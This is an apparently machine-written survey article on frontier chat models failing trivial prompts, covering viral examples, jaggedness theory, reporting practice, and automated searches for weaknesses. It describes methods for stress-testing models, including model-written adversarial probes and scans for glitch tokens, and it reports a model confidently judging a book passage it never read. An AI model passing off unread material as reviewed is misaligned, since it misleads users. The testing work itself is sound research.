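# Failures of Frontier Chat Models on Trivial Prompts

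## What counts as a trivial failure

The strongest large language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write software and prove theorems, but they sometimes give wrong answers to questions that almost anyone can answer. One example is based on a traditional puzzle in which a man must ferry his fox, his chicken and his corn across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides him. He cannot leave the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the corn, so he needs seven crossings. In early 2025 the software company Salesforce posed a version in which the boat holds all three, so everyone can cross in a single trip. Two leading reasoning models of the time gave the traditional solution anyway. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the error persists. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test made of elementary questions, Kelly,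 Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found models still giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle with an altered condition.

A trivial failure is a clear error on a prompt that most people handle correctly at once and without expertise. The prompt must have a clear right answer, and the model must be able to do far harder things.

### The three tests

Collections of easy questions define "easy" differently. Salesforce admitted any question that it expected at least 10% of high-school students to solve, though most of its questions are simpler than that. Tang (2026) aims in *BrainBench* for questions that any person would answer correctly in seconds. ObviousBench's draft project page, *Where obvious tasks still break language models*, describes prompts that a careful person can solve directly. Questions that most students miss, or that people get right only with care, are not trivial.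 When Kelly and colleagues asked four people to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of them left a letter out or added one, so the same mistake by a model is unremarkable.

A prompt has a clear answer when reasonable people would not defend the model's reply. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive, and excluded every scenario in which both actions were acceptable. Faults of style do not count. ObviousBench scores formatting separately, so a correct answer with extra prose is not the main kind of failure. Some inputs have no correct answer because they make no sense. For these, the test is whether people agree on what an acceptable reply would do, which is usually to point out the problem or ask what the user meant.

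Failures on trivial prompts are worth studying because they contrast with success on much harder work. Kelly and colleagues contrast them with gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and a machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. A small, cheap model that fails an easy question may just be weak, so anyone judging a report has to know which model answered, and this is not always obvious. Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, of the GPT-4o era, although many users would expect the voice assistant to be the best one.

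Kelly and colleagues chose their questions by three similar criteria, which they call Simplicity, Relatability and Shock Value. By Simplicity they mean how easily one can explain the task and the error. They checked for ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers in a separate audit.

### Four kinds of input

Some easy questions have a **hidden constraint**, an unstated condition that decides the answer. The best-known case asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to be. Tang has a relative of it: "Should I walk or drive my rental car to the return lot?" In each, a conspicuous cue such as a short distance or a low price favours one action, and a fact that nobody mentions rules it out. Li and colleagues sort the facts into five families:

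- presence: the object has to be at the destination;
- capability: the means cannot do the job;
- validity: a precondition does not hold;
- scope: the service is not on offer, as at a cheap copy shop that cannot certify a document;
- procedural: someone has missed a step or a time window.

The fox and chicken puzzle is an example of a **familiar puzzle with a changed detail**. The prompt states the deciding fact, but the model answers the famous version instead. Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of the wrong answers in their test to this error and the acceptance of false premises combined. That share is approximate, because a language model assigned the labels and the researchers only spot-checked them.

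A third sort of input is a **sound question with an irrelevant addition**. Li and colleagues wrote such additions as controls. One scenario about moving a couch includes "the couch has a light gray fabric cover", a detail a person would ignore. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists distracting information among the causes of reasoning failures, but the study it cites for this is from 2023 and so cannot show that today's strongest models fail this way.

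The last category is **nonsense questions and meaningless strings** that a person would dismiss, such as a request for an emoji that does not exist or a line of random characters. A model fails when it treats the input as valid or its reply degenerates into gibberish.

It helps to keep the four kinds separate because a reader has to supply a hidden constraint but ignore an irrelevant detail. A model that developers have pushed to look for unstated conditions may start to find them where there are none, and Li and colleagues found current models applying constraints that were absent. The four kinds also leave out misread pictures, which can pass all three tests, for instance when a model miscounts the coffee mugs in the foreground. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined.

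### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A common word is often a single token, and a rarer word may take several. The model receives each token as a unit, without its letters spelled out, which is one reason questions about spelling can be difficult for it.

To write, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them (a step called sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose that at the decisive point "walk" scores 2 higher than "drive", and that no other token is in play. At a temperature of 1, the model will write "walk" about 88% of the time and "drive"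 about 12%. At 0.7, the split is about 95 to 5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "walk" approaches 100%.

The same prompt can yield different answers, so two users who each ask once can honestly report opposite results. Researchers therefore collect several independent answers, called runs, for each prompt. Li and colleagues collected seven or ten per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and Kelly and colleagues collected six at each provider's default setting. Song and colleagues distinguish outright failure from performance that looks adequate but is unstable, and an observer cannot tell from a single run which of the two is present.

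Most current models can also write text for themselves before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write. On Kelly and colleagues' questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 79% correct at low effort, with about 32 tokens of reasoning per answer, and 92% at maximum effort, with about 6,340 tokens. The setting made no measurable difference for Gemini 4 Neon. A failure report that omits the effort level is therefore hard to interpret.

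Results also depend on whether the user reaches the model through a chat app or a developer interface (API). A chat app usually puts a system prompt (standing instructions) ahead of the user's message. It may also give the model a search engine or a calculator, carry over notes from earlier conversations, or send the question to a different model. An API lets a programmer choose the model and settings, and write the system prompt or leave it empty. Li and colleagues left it empty in their main experiment, and Kelly and colleagues used no system prompt and no tools. Their results describe the model under those conditions, and the answers a customer gets in the app can be better or worse.

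A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right, averaged over runs if there are several. A score needs a human baseline for comparison. For a benchmark of common-sense and trick questions, Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page gives a human baseline of 84%, from nine people who tried some of the questions. Because a score is an average, a score of 97% doesn't show which questions the model got wrong.

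### Jagged ability

The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". It comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), first released as a working paper in September 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting. On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On another task, chosen because it was beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without. The two kinds of task looked about equally hard to people, and the consultants could not easily tell which were within the model's ability.

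That evidence concerns professionals and a model from 2023, on tasks that were far from trivial. The focus moved to silly errors on 25 July 2024, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" in a post to describe models that solve complex mathematical problems but stumble on very easy ones. His example was a model that wrongly answered which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the exchange that followed. Within minutes, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, pointed Karpathy to that paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

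People's abilities are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness relative to people. For each ability, it expresses the model's score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and it uses the spread of those numbers as an index. In a toy example with two abilities, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 above human experts in competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro is above the same baselines by 2.29 and 0.47, which makes it less jagged, with an index of 0.91. A model that was equally bad at everything would have an index of zero. The index is too coarse to identify trivial failures, since a model can fail trivial prompts even in an ability where its average score is very high.

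### Gans's model of hidden unreliability

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) works at that finer scale to explain how a tool can be good on average and still fail in places its users cannot foresee.

Picture all possible tasks as points on a line. The correct answer drifts randomly along it (a Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers and distant ones need not. The AI has the correct answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. For a task x between two known points a and b, the expected squared error is

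(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

This is zero at both ends of a gap of length L, largest in the middle, and L/6 on average. Wide gaps are therefore bad places to ask a question, but the user does not know where those gaps are.

Users land in the wide gaps between known points more often than a count of gaps would suggest. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, although the average span of the bridge is 5 metres. If the known points fall at random with density λ, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. The expected error is then 1/(3λ), twice the result from a benchmark that weights every gap equally.

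In this analogy, more training means more known points. Doubling their density shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and every error shrinks or stays the same. But the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, and the ratio of experienced to average span remains 1.36. Gans uses this to explain why headline scores can rise while surprising failures persist. He treats the extra reasoning in reasoning modes as another noisy clue about the answer, which helps most in the widest gaps and caps the error there. But each use takes time or money, and a user who cannot see the gaps does not know when to use it.

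Gans does not fit the model to data, and he says he chose Brownian motion for convenience. The penalty also depends on users' tasks being spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about well-covered topics, they will fare better than the formula implies. The altered riddle is harder to explain. In the formula, errors are smallest near points the AI already knows, but a famous puzzle with one word changed is about as close to a known point as wording allows. Either distance has to mean something other than similarity of wording, or these failures need a separate explanation.

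The model's account of information seems to be its safest part. For a user who can tolerate an error of q, relying on the AI everywhere is worthwhile on average only if q is at least 1/(3λ). A user who could see the local error would rely on the AI only where the error was below q, and would always gain something. People ordinarily make up for missing information by extrapolating. Mitchell (2026) observes in *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in a person, but not in AI. Someone who has watched an AI handle a difficult contract will reasonably assume that it can handle a simple errand, and will probably not check. The consultants in the 2023 experiment, working within their own expertise, tended to rely on the AI too much.

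Failures on simple prompts matter more when nobody checks each answer. A company that sends a model 1,000 simple questions a day and gets 99% of them right still receives ten wrong answers a day, with no sign of which ones they are. Users learn where a model is weak by trial and error, but Gans's analysis suggests that they learn slowly when tasks vary widely. People who stop giving a model some type of task after a bad experience also won't find out when a later version gets it right.

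## Collecting failures that users have reported

Most of the well-known trivial failures were first reported on social media. Kelly and colleagues began work on their test by collecting widely shared posts from X and Reddit showing newly released models making elementary errors. The errors covered five areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, keeping to constraints, and questions with a false premise. Such posts are useful for identifying kinds of failure, but they are much weaker evidence about a particular model because they rarely give the version, the settings or the number of attempts.

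### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kevin (@knowmadd) asked the chatbots Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral a question that began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and other people began testing more models.

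Wunderlich worked at Opper, a company that gives programmers access to many models through a single service. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes giving each model the same prompt once and then ten more times, with no system prompt and the provider's default settings. The model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a field with its reasoning. On the single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive".

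| Correct runs out of 10 | Number of models | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5 (5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (4), among others |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others |

Wunderlich writes that the results got worse on repetition, but the overall share of correct answers only fell from 21% on the single run to 20% across the 530 repeats. The repeats showed which of the single answers had been luck. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose "drive" the first time but "walk" in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six runs out of ten. Recording only the word "drive" would also have missed Sonar's bizarre argument for it, that walking burns calories and that producing the food to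 replace them pollutes more than the drive.

The scores do not follow the models' age or size. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 was right seven times, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. This doesn't prove that the later OpenAI models have less common sense, since default settings can differ in how much a model reasons before it answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least, a second tester got the same result. In a controlled study of prompting that moved the car wash to 100 metres, Jo got no correct answer in 20 runs without a system prompt. Opper also asked 10,000 people the question, and many of them did not say "drive".

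These tests used an API. Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tested the chat apps available to ordinary subscribers and logged 89 runs between March and May 2026. The prompt was slightly different ("My car is dirty. The carwash is 100 feet away", followed by the same question). Of the 89 answers, 55 were correct. In the May runs, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking when the app's thinking mode was off. With thinking mode on, all except GPT-5.4 recommended driving.

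With thinking off, the four GPT models also gave the same wrong answer word for word. Horrocks concludes that the app was routing all four model names through one shared path. This is plausible, because separately sampled answers of that length rarely match exactly, but only OpenAI could confirm it. Either way, screenshots of those four answers would not be four independent failures.

Later models still gave different answers. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll of models from around mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 answered "drive" and GPT-5.5 answered "walk". Opper doesn't give a reasoning setting for GPT-5.5, so its answer is compatible with Horrocks's finding. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) illustrates the error with answers from Gemini and DeepSeek, without naming the versions, and reports that GPT-5.5 and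 Claude Opus 4.7 often fell for related traps.

Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* that the question no longer works, because it is on Reddit and "It's been learned." GPT-5.5's answer shows that this is not true of every model. When a model answers correctly, the publicity makes it hard to know whether it worked out the answer or learned it in training. The poll also can't be used to judge the models on sale at the end of 2026. Kelly and colleagues finished writing the questions for their November paper in late July, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after that.

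Small changes of wording can reverse the result. In a second poll, also headed *I want to wash my car*, the question ended "Should I walk to the car wash or take my car?" All six models chose the car, including GPT-5.4, which had failed Horrocks's version with thinking on and off. GPT-5.4 failed again in French, in Opper's *Je doit laver ma voiture*, where it recommended going on foot while noting that the car would of course have to get there at some point. Opper's page lists that answer as a vote for "No", which only makes sense as a reply to "by car or on foot?" if one reads the full text.

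### Questions about things that do not exist

In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT could make a long string of wrong guesses when they asked whether there is a seahorse emoji, though none exists. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* quotes answers from GPT-5 that begin with "yes", offer a fish, a unicorn or a dragon, withdraw it and try again. One user got dozens of emojis this way and another got hundreds. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved similarly when Futurism, the news site Tangermann writes for, asked it the same question. Google's AI Mode, a search assistant that runs on Gemini, correctly said that no such emoji exists.

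The German technology publisher heise got correct answers from Gemini and Meta AI as well. Its article *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini also mentioned that AI models hallucinate this emoji and that people were discussing it on TikTok and Reddit. Gemini evidently had access to reports of other models' failures, so it can't be compared fairly with GPT-5. The article attributes the loop, in which the model keeps offering emojis and rejecting them, to the model outputting the nearest symbols it has. A plain "yes" would be a mistake that many people also make, because they misremember a seahorse emoji, but the loop is clearly a failure.

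Later that month, a question about American football produced the same pattern. Reddit users asked ChatGPT whether there is an "NFL team whose name doesn't end with the letter 's'", and again the answer is no. In *ChatGPT Has a Stroke When You Ask It This Specific Question*, Landymore describes a reply in which ChatGPT said there were two such teams, named the Miami Dolphins and the Green Bay Packers, marked both as ending in "s", and continued for several paragraphs without reaching the right answer. Some other users' replies eventually reached it. Futurism got similar results when it tried the question. At the time, ChatGPT divided questions between a light model and a slower reasoning model, and Landymore suspects that the light one handled this question. The users' posts could have helped to test this guess if they had recorded the mode.

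The seahorse and football reports are about GPT-5, which OpenAI has replaced several times since. Both questions are now famous, so a less familiar missing emoji or a different question about team names would be a better test of whether current models still loop.

In a case from the second half of 2026, a tester asked a model about a real book that it had no access to. The book, *Doctor Fry*, is Derek Winterbottom's biography of an English headmaster. It was printed in 2,000 copies in 1977, and there seems to be no digital version. The tester, who owned a copy, told GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, that they had just finished the chapter on Fry's time teaching at Durham. They then asked, "What do you make of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricketing abilities?"

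Someone who had not read the book would say so, but the model replied that the description was "slightly generous" and suggested why the biographer might have exaggerated. It based its review of the missing passage on online records of Fry's school cricket and Winterbottom's own account of writing the book. The answers were much the same at every reasoning setting, and none disclosed that the model had no access to the text. When the tester added a request to avoid unsubstantiated claims, only one setting produced an answer that avoided them.

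Early in 2026, SlashGear's *4 Simple Questions ChatGPT Still Can't Answer* had observed that invented sources, a common fault a year before, no longer seemed to be much of a problem in ChatGPT. The *Doctor Fry* answers are harder to catch than an invented source, because the book exists and the background facts are real. The tester has not published what Winterbottom wrote, so that the question will still work on future models. Readers cannot check which details were wrong, but they can see the more basic error in the published replies, where the model judges a passage it had not read.

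### Older questions and newer ones

Two questions from 2024 still come up in arguments about AI. The first is how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry" (three). Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* collected posts about it that August. In one, the novelist John Scalzi described talking a chatbot into accepting the correct number, but it gave the wrong one when asked again in the same conversation. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced "at long last" that it could count them. Users then asked about "cranberry", which also has three, and TechRadar (2026) reported that ChatGPT got it wrong.

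The other question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, which Karpathy made famous in July 2024. That report concerns a model of the time, so a collector should file it under that date until someone has tried the question again on a current model.

Strong models now do well on collections of short trick questions, at least when they can reason before answering. *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026* (2026) covers 94 such prompts, including altered riddles and traps that depend on literal wording. Six configurations of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 each got 92 or 93 right, and at least one configuration answered each prompt correctly. Five ran at high reasoning settings or above, and all six ran inside programming tools. In a chat app with thinking off, GPT-5.5 recommended walking to the car wash, so these scores may not reflect what a casual user sees.

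Many of the newer failures involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues published two examples that models from several companies got wrong in 2026. In one, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of an image that "do not have steam rising from them", and the answer is four. In the other, the task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, and the answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue. The researchers wrote new questions for the final test because a question that has gone viral may already be in the training data. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, so anyone looking for their failures should expect to read many correct answers first.

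### When the fault lies outside the model

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation whenever the name "David Mayer" appeared. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect.

This looks like a trivial failure, since anyone can repeat a name, but the cause was probably a filter outside the model that checked its output for certain names. The error message was the same whatever the user had asked, whereas the seahorse replies differed from one attempt to the next. The error also appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, where a correct reply, but not the prompt, would contain the name in its normal order.

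OpenAI had not replied when 404 Media published its article, so the article does not settle the cause. It did rule out a link to the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which cites work by both professors, because other writers cited there caused no error. Turley had complained in 2023 that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim about him, which would be a motive for blocking his name but would not explain the other two. Turley also said that nobody had contacted him.

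If an app's filters cause a failure, a collector should log it as a fault in the product rather than in the model. Trying the same prompt through the API can help to identify the cause, because the app's filters may not apply there. If the model answers normally through the API, the fault is probably in the app.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A genuine screenshot proves that a product displayed a particular answer once. This refutes a claim that the model never makes the mistake, but it doesn't show how often the mistake happens. Anyone can edit the text on a web page before capturing it, so including a link to the shared conversation makes the evidence more reliable.

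Users who report a failure usually don't say which model they used. In February 2026, readers of Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, discussed an easy mathematics problem that ChatGPT had got wrong. One commenter asked which models everyone was talking about. Another called the non-reasoning versions "pretty much useless for math" and said that working mathematicians used versions costing $250 a month, which could take half an hour to answer. Readers can learn almost nothing about the $250 versions from an error made by a non-reasoning one.

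Settings can matter as much as the model. In Horrocks's May runs, Grok 4.3 failed the car wash question in the default Auto mode but passed in Fast and Expert modes. GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft Copilot. Horrocks credits the Copilot result partly to a longer prompt there, which told the system to ignore files and web searches and rely on its own reasoning. Both the product and the prompt changed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

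A screenshot of the last exchange also hides earlier messages. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025) gives an example with a voice version of GPT-4o. The riddle says that Sally has three brothers, each with two sisters, and asks how many sisters Sally has. The model answered correctly when the riddle came first, but incorrectly when the user began with "Hey, how's it going?" With one conversation of each kind, the difference could be chance, but readers who saw only a cropped screenshot wouldn't know that there had been a greeting.

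Long comic exchanges have the same problem. IBM describes a video in which the entertainer Phil Nguyen asks ChatGPT how to drink from a cup whose "top is sealed and the bottom is open". The cup is upside down. ChatGPT called it a "gag gift or novelty cup", and when Nguyen turned it over on camera, said it "must be one of those reversible cups". The first reply is a fair example of failure on a trivial prompt, but by the last reply the conversation already contained the model's own mistake.

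The **number of tries** also affects which failures get reported. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in 1% of runs and 500 people each try it once. The chance that at least one person sees a wrong answer is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, and on average five will. Only those five have something funny to post. Single runs can also mislead about whether a model has changed. DeepSeek R1 failed Horrocks's test on 27 April and passed on 3 May, which Horrocks attributes to an update. But an unchanged model that was right half the time would fail and then pass in a quarter of such pairs of runs.

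Selection also happens when somebody tries many prompts and shares only the one that made the model fail. Researchers do this deliberately. Wu and colleagues kept prompts that a strong model had failed, but they state that their test is designed to expose weaknesses and not to estimate how often failures happen in everyday use, a warning that social media posts seldom include.

### What a usable report contains

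Horrocks's methodology page, *The Carwash Test*, is a good model for someone who has only a chat app. Horrocks opens a new chat, enters the prompt once exactly as written, and scores the first reply without asking "are you sure?" or pressing any feedback button. The log records the reasoning mode, and a repeat on another date gets its own entry. Horrocks then deletes each chat so it cannot influence later runs. It is important that the transcripts are public, because a sceptic can no longer open the original chat.

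Most of those entries are single runs, so the main thing to add is repeated runs. A report needs the following so that another person can check and rerun it.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text, including language and typing errors, and any image as a file | GPT-5.4 passed when the car wash question ended "take my car" |
| Model | The full name and, where there is one, the dated snapshot | Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash during 2026, as Kelly and colleagues found |
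| Access | Chat app, API or another company's product | The David Mayer error probably came from software around the model |
| Settings | Reasoning mode, temperature, system prompt, search and other tools, memory | GPT-5.5 passed Horrocks's test only with thinking on |
| Conversation | Every earlier message, or a note that the chat was new | Small talk came before the wrong answer about Sally |
| Date | The day of each run | Providers can change a model without changing its name |
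| Runs | The number of attempts, the number wrong, and every reply in full | Sonar was right once and then wrong ten times |
| Right answer | The expected reply and the reason for it | Readers may dispute it |
| Search | How many other prompts the person tried first | One failure in three prompts means more than one in 300 |

The full replies are worth keeping even when the answer is a single word. Jo first scored the car wash runs with a program that looked for "walk" and "drive". Nearly every reply discussed both options, so the program labeled them all ambiguous and scored every version of the prompt zero. Jo had to write new rules that looked for the recommendation.

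Futurium's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), posted on a European Commission discussion site in July, is long and careful but impossible to check. It names GPT-5.6 Thinking as its author and describes a mistake by a newly released model. When a user remarked that several people were asking about video work, the model gave business advice, though the user was more interested in a technical experiment. The article paraphrases the remark, omits the transcript and does not identify the user. Whether the advice was a mistake depends on the user's earlier conversations, which nobody else can read. The account may be accurate, and the article acknowledges that one interaction cannot invalidate a benchmark, but other testers do not have the exact prompt to run.

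## Searching for new failures

Users report failures only after a model is in public use, and their reports tend to be about whichever question has gone viral. Testers who want to find failures sooner have to search for them. The simplest way is to write easy questions by hand and keep the ones a model gets wrong, as Kelly and colleagues did. But people write slowly and may reuse tricks they already know, so much of the recent work automates the search.

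### Letting one model write tests for another

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which one language model writes questions for another, the target. ProbeLLM first asks the target questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected a set number of wrong answers. The search then starts from the questions the target got wrong. A tester could start from other prompts instead, such as a file of user reports.

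From then on, every new question is a follow-up to an earlier one, so the questions form a tree. ProbeLLM has two strategies for writing follow-ups. "Macro" is a search for weaknesses in new areas. The program sorts the questions so far by topic, shows the writer a typical question from each group, and asks for a new one on a different topic. "Micro" is a search around a single question, changing details such as names or attributes to see whether the same error comes back.

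To decide which question to follow up, ProbeLLM uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It gives each candidate the score

f + β√(ln N / n)

where f is the share of the candidate's follow-ups that the target failed, n is the number of follow-ups tried from it, N is the number tried from its parent, and β is a constant. The first term favours questions that have already led to failures, and the second favours questions that the search has barely explored. Suppose that question A has had 15 follow-ups with nine failures, question B has had five with two failures, and their parent's count is 20. With β at 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05 and B scores 0.4 + 0.77 = 1.17, so the search turns to B despite its lower failure rate. With β at 0.5, A wins by 0.82 to 0.79 and the search keeps digging where it has already found something. The same rule decides between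 Macro and Micro.

The writer can search the web and run Python code to compose a question and work out the reference answer. The target then answers, and a third model, called an LLM judge (here GPT-5.2), compares the answer with the reference. The result updates the counts along the branch, and the process repeats. In the main experiment, ProbeLLM wrote 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, language understanding, short programs, common sense and popular misconceptions.

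The last step sorts the failures into types. A model describes each error in words, and the program turns the question and description together into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Two questions on different topics can therefore land in the same group if the target went wrong in the same way. To label a group, a model reads a few typical failures and some from the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the target got right. The pairs guard against labels that are too broad, such as "cannot read timetables" when the target fails one question about a train timetable but passes a near-identical one.

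Huang and colleagues tried this on 12 models. GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, failed 31% to 46% of the questions, depending on the benchmark, and the older Llama 3.1 8B failed 71% to 90%. Llama failed only 35% to 67% of the questions from two earlier automated methods. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models, the average failure rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure types fell from 16 to five. The sorting is rough, because 32% to 51% of the failures fitted no group for the five models with published figures.

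The search is designed to target each model's weaknesses, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. They are more useful for estimating the cost of finding a failure. Each question cost less than ten cents on average, so all 500 cost less than $50 per model. At GPT-5.2's failure rate, that is at most about 33 cents per failure.

ProbeLLM has no step that checks whether a person would find a question easy, which is the bigger problem for someone looking for trivial failures. As models improve, the failures it finds shift towards specialist science. One group of GPT-5.2 failures concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in electron spin spectroscopy. A tester would have to start from easy prompts, tell the question writer to keep the follow-ups easy, and discard any that people find hard. Micro is probably the more useful strategy, since a tester can use it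 to check whether the car wash error also occurs with a tyre shop.

The same mismatch affects JaggedBench, an automated search for weaknesses that Luo, Zhang and colleagues published in 2026. Kelly and colleagues count it among the studies that mostly alter hard problems, such as competition mathematics. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, by Hou, Xiao and colleagues, describes a system that rewrites a math problem, checks that the meaning is unchanged, and repeats the process to find a version that the target model fails. A failure on a reworded competition problem is evidence that the model's skill is fragile, but few people could answer either version at a glance. Hou and Xiao's method should work just as well on easy questions.

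Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROMPT2BOX*, deal only with the sorting. Their method writes no new prompts. It takes prompts for which a model's answers already have scores, and looks for areas where the scores are low. An ordinary embedding makes each prompt a point, so "write a romantic story" and "write a romantic adventure story about a robot" end up side by side, and a bad score on the second makes the model look weak at the first. PROMPT2BOX gives each prompt a box instead, and more general prompts get bigger boxes. The extent to which prompt a is a special case of prompt b is then

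Vol(a ∩ b) / Vol(a),

which equals 1 when box a lies entirely inside box b.

On scored answers from 17 models, the boxes revealed 13.5% more weaknesses than points did. The models are old, such as Llama 2 13B Chat, so the weaknesses are of little interest now. The paper's premise is that more specific prompts are harder because fewer answers satisfy them. Trivial failures often break that rule, which suggests another use for the boxes. A low-scoring large box that contains high-scoring small boxes would show where a model handles the special cases but fails the plain one.

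### Scanning the vocabulary

Some failures come from a single token, and a tester with access to the model's files can look for these systematically. The token vocabulary is fixed before training starts. In the usual method, byte-pair encoding, a program starts from the single bytes in a sample of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

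A token can enter the vocabulary this way and then hardly appear in training. One cause is that the sample includes a website that the developers later leave out of the training data, so the vocabulary keeps strings that were common only on that site. Another is that some tokens mainly serve as intermediate steps in building longer ones. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, whose tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) forms "rastructure" on the way to "Infrastructure". In normal text the final merge nearly always follows, so "rastructure" rarely reaches the model as a separate token. A token that makes the model misbehave for reasons like these is called a glitch token.

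Glitch tokens became widely known in early 2023 through *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, a post by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins. While grouping tokens by their embeddings, they noticed strange strings near the centre of the whole set. OpenAI's models of the time often could not repeat these strings. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When asked to repeat it, one model answered "distribute". OpenAI's later tokenizers split the name into ordinary pieces, so it no longer works as a test.

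Under-trained tokens are visible in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A model typically has an input vector for reading each token and an output vector for scoring it as the next one. Training mainly adjusts an input vector when its token appears, so the input vector of an unseen token stays close to where it started. Each training step also lowers the scores of tokens other than the correct next one. Unseen tokens are never correct, so their output vectors become more alike. A scan can therefore rank the vocabulary by similarity to tokens known to be unused.

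*CHECK YOUR LLM'S SECRET DICTIONARY!* (Miyashita, 2026) applies a different calculation to the output vectors of GPT-OSS-120B and, without running the model, recovers a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch. This shows that the weights can contain the signal, but one token is not enough to estimate how many others the method would miss. GlitchMiner (2026) does run the model, searching for the tokens that leave it most uncertain about what to write when it has to repeat them. It picks the next candidates using gradients, which indicate how changing the token would affect that uncertainty.

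An odd vector is only a reason to suspect a token. To confirm the suspicion, the tester asks the model to repeat the token's string. This task is also clearly trivial, since anyone can copy a short string. Typical false positives are fragments of multi-byte characters, which nobody could type, and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from real text because it merges the letters differently. The tester can identify the second kind by running the string back through the tokenizer.

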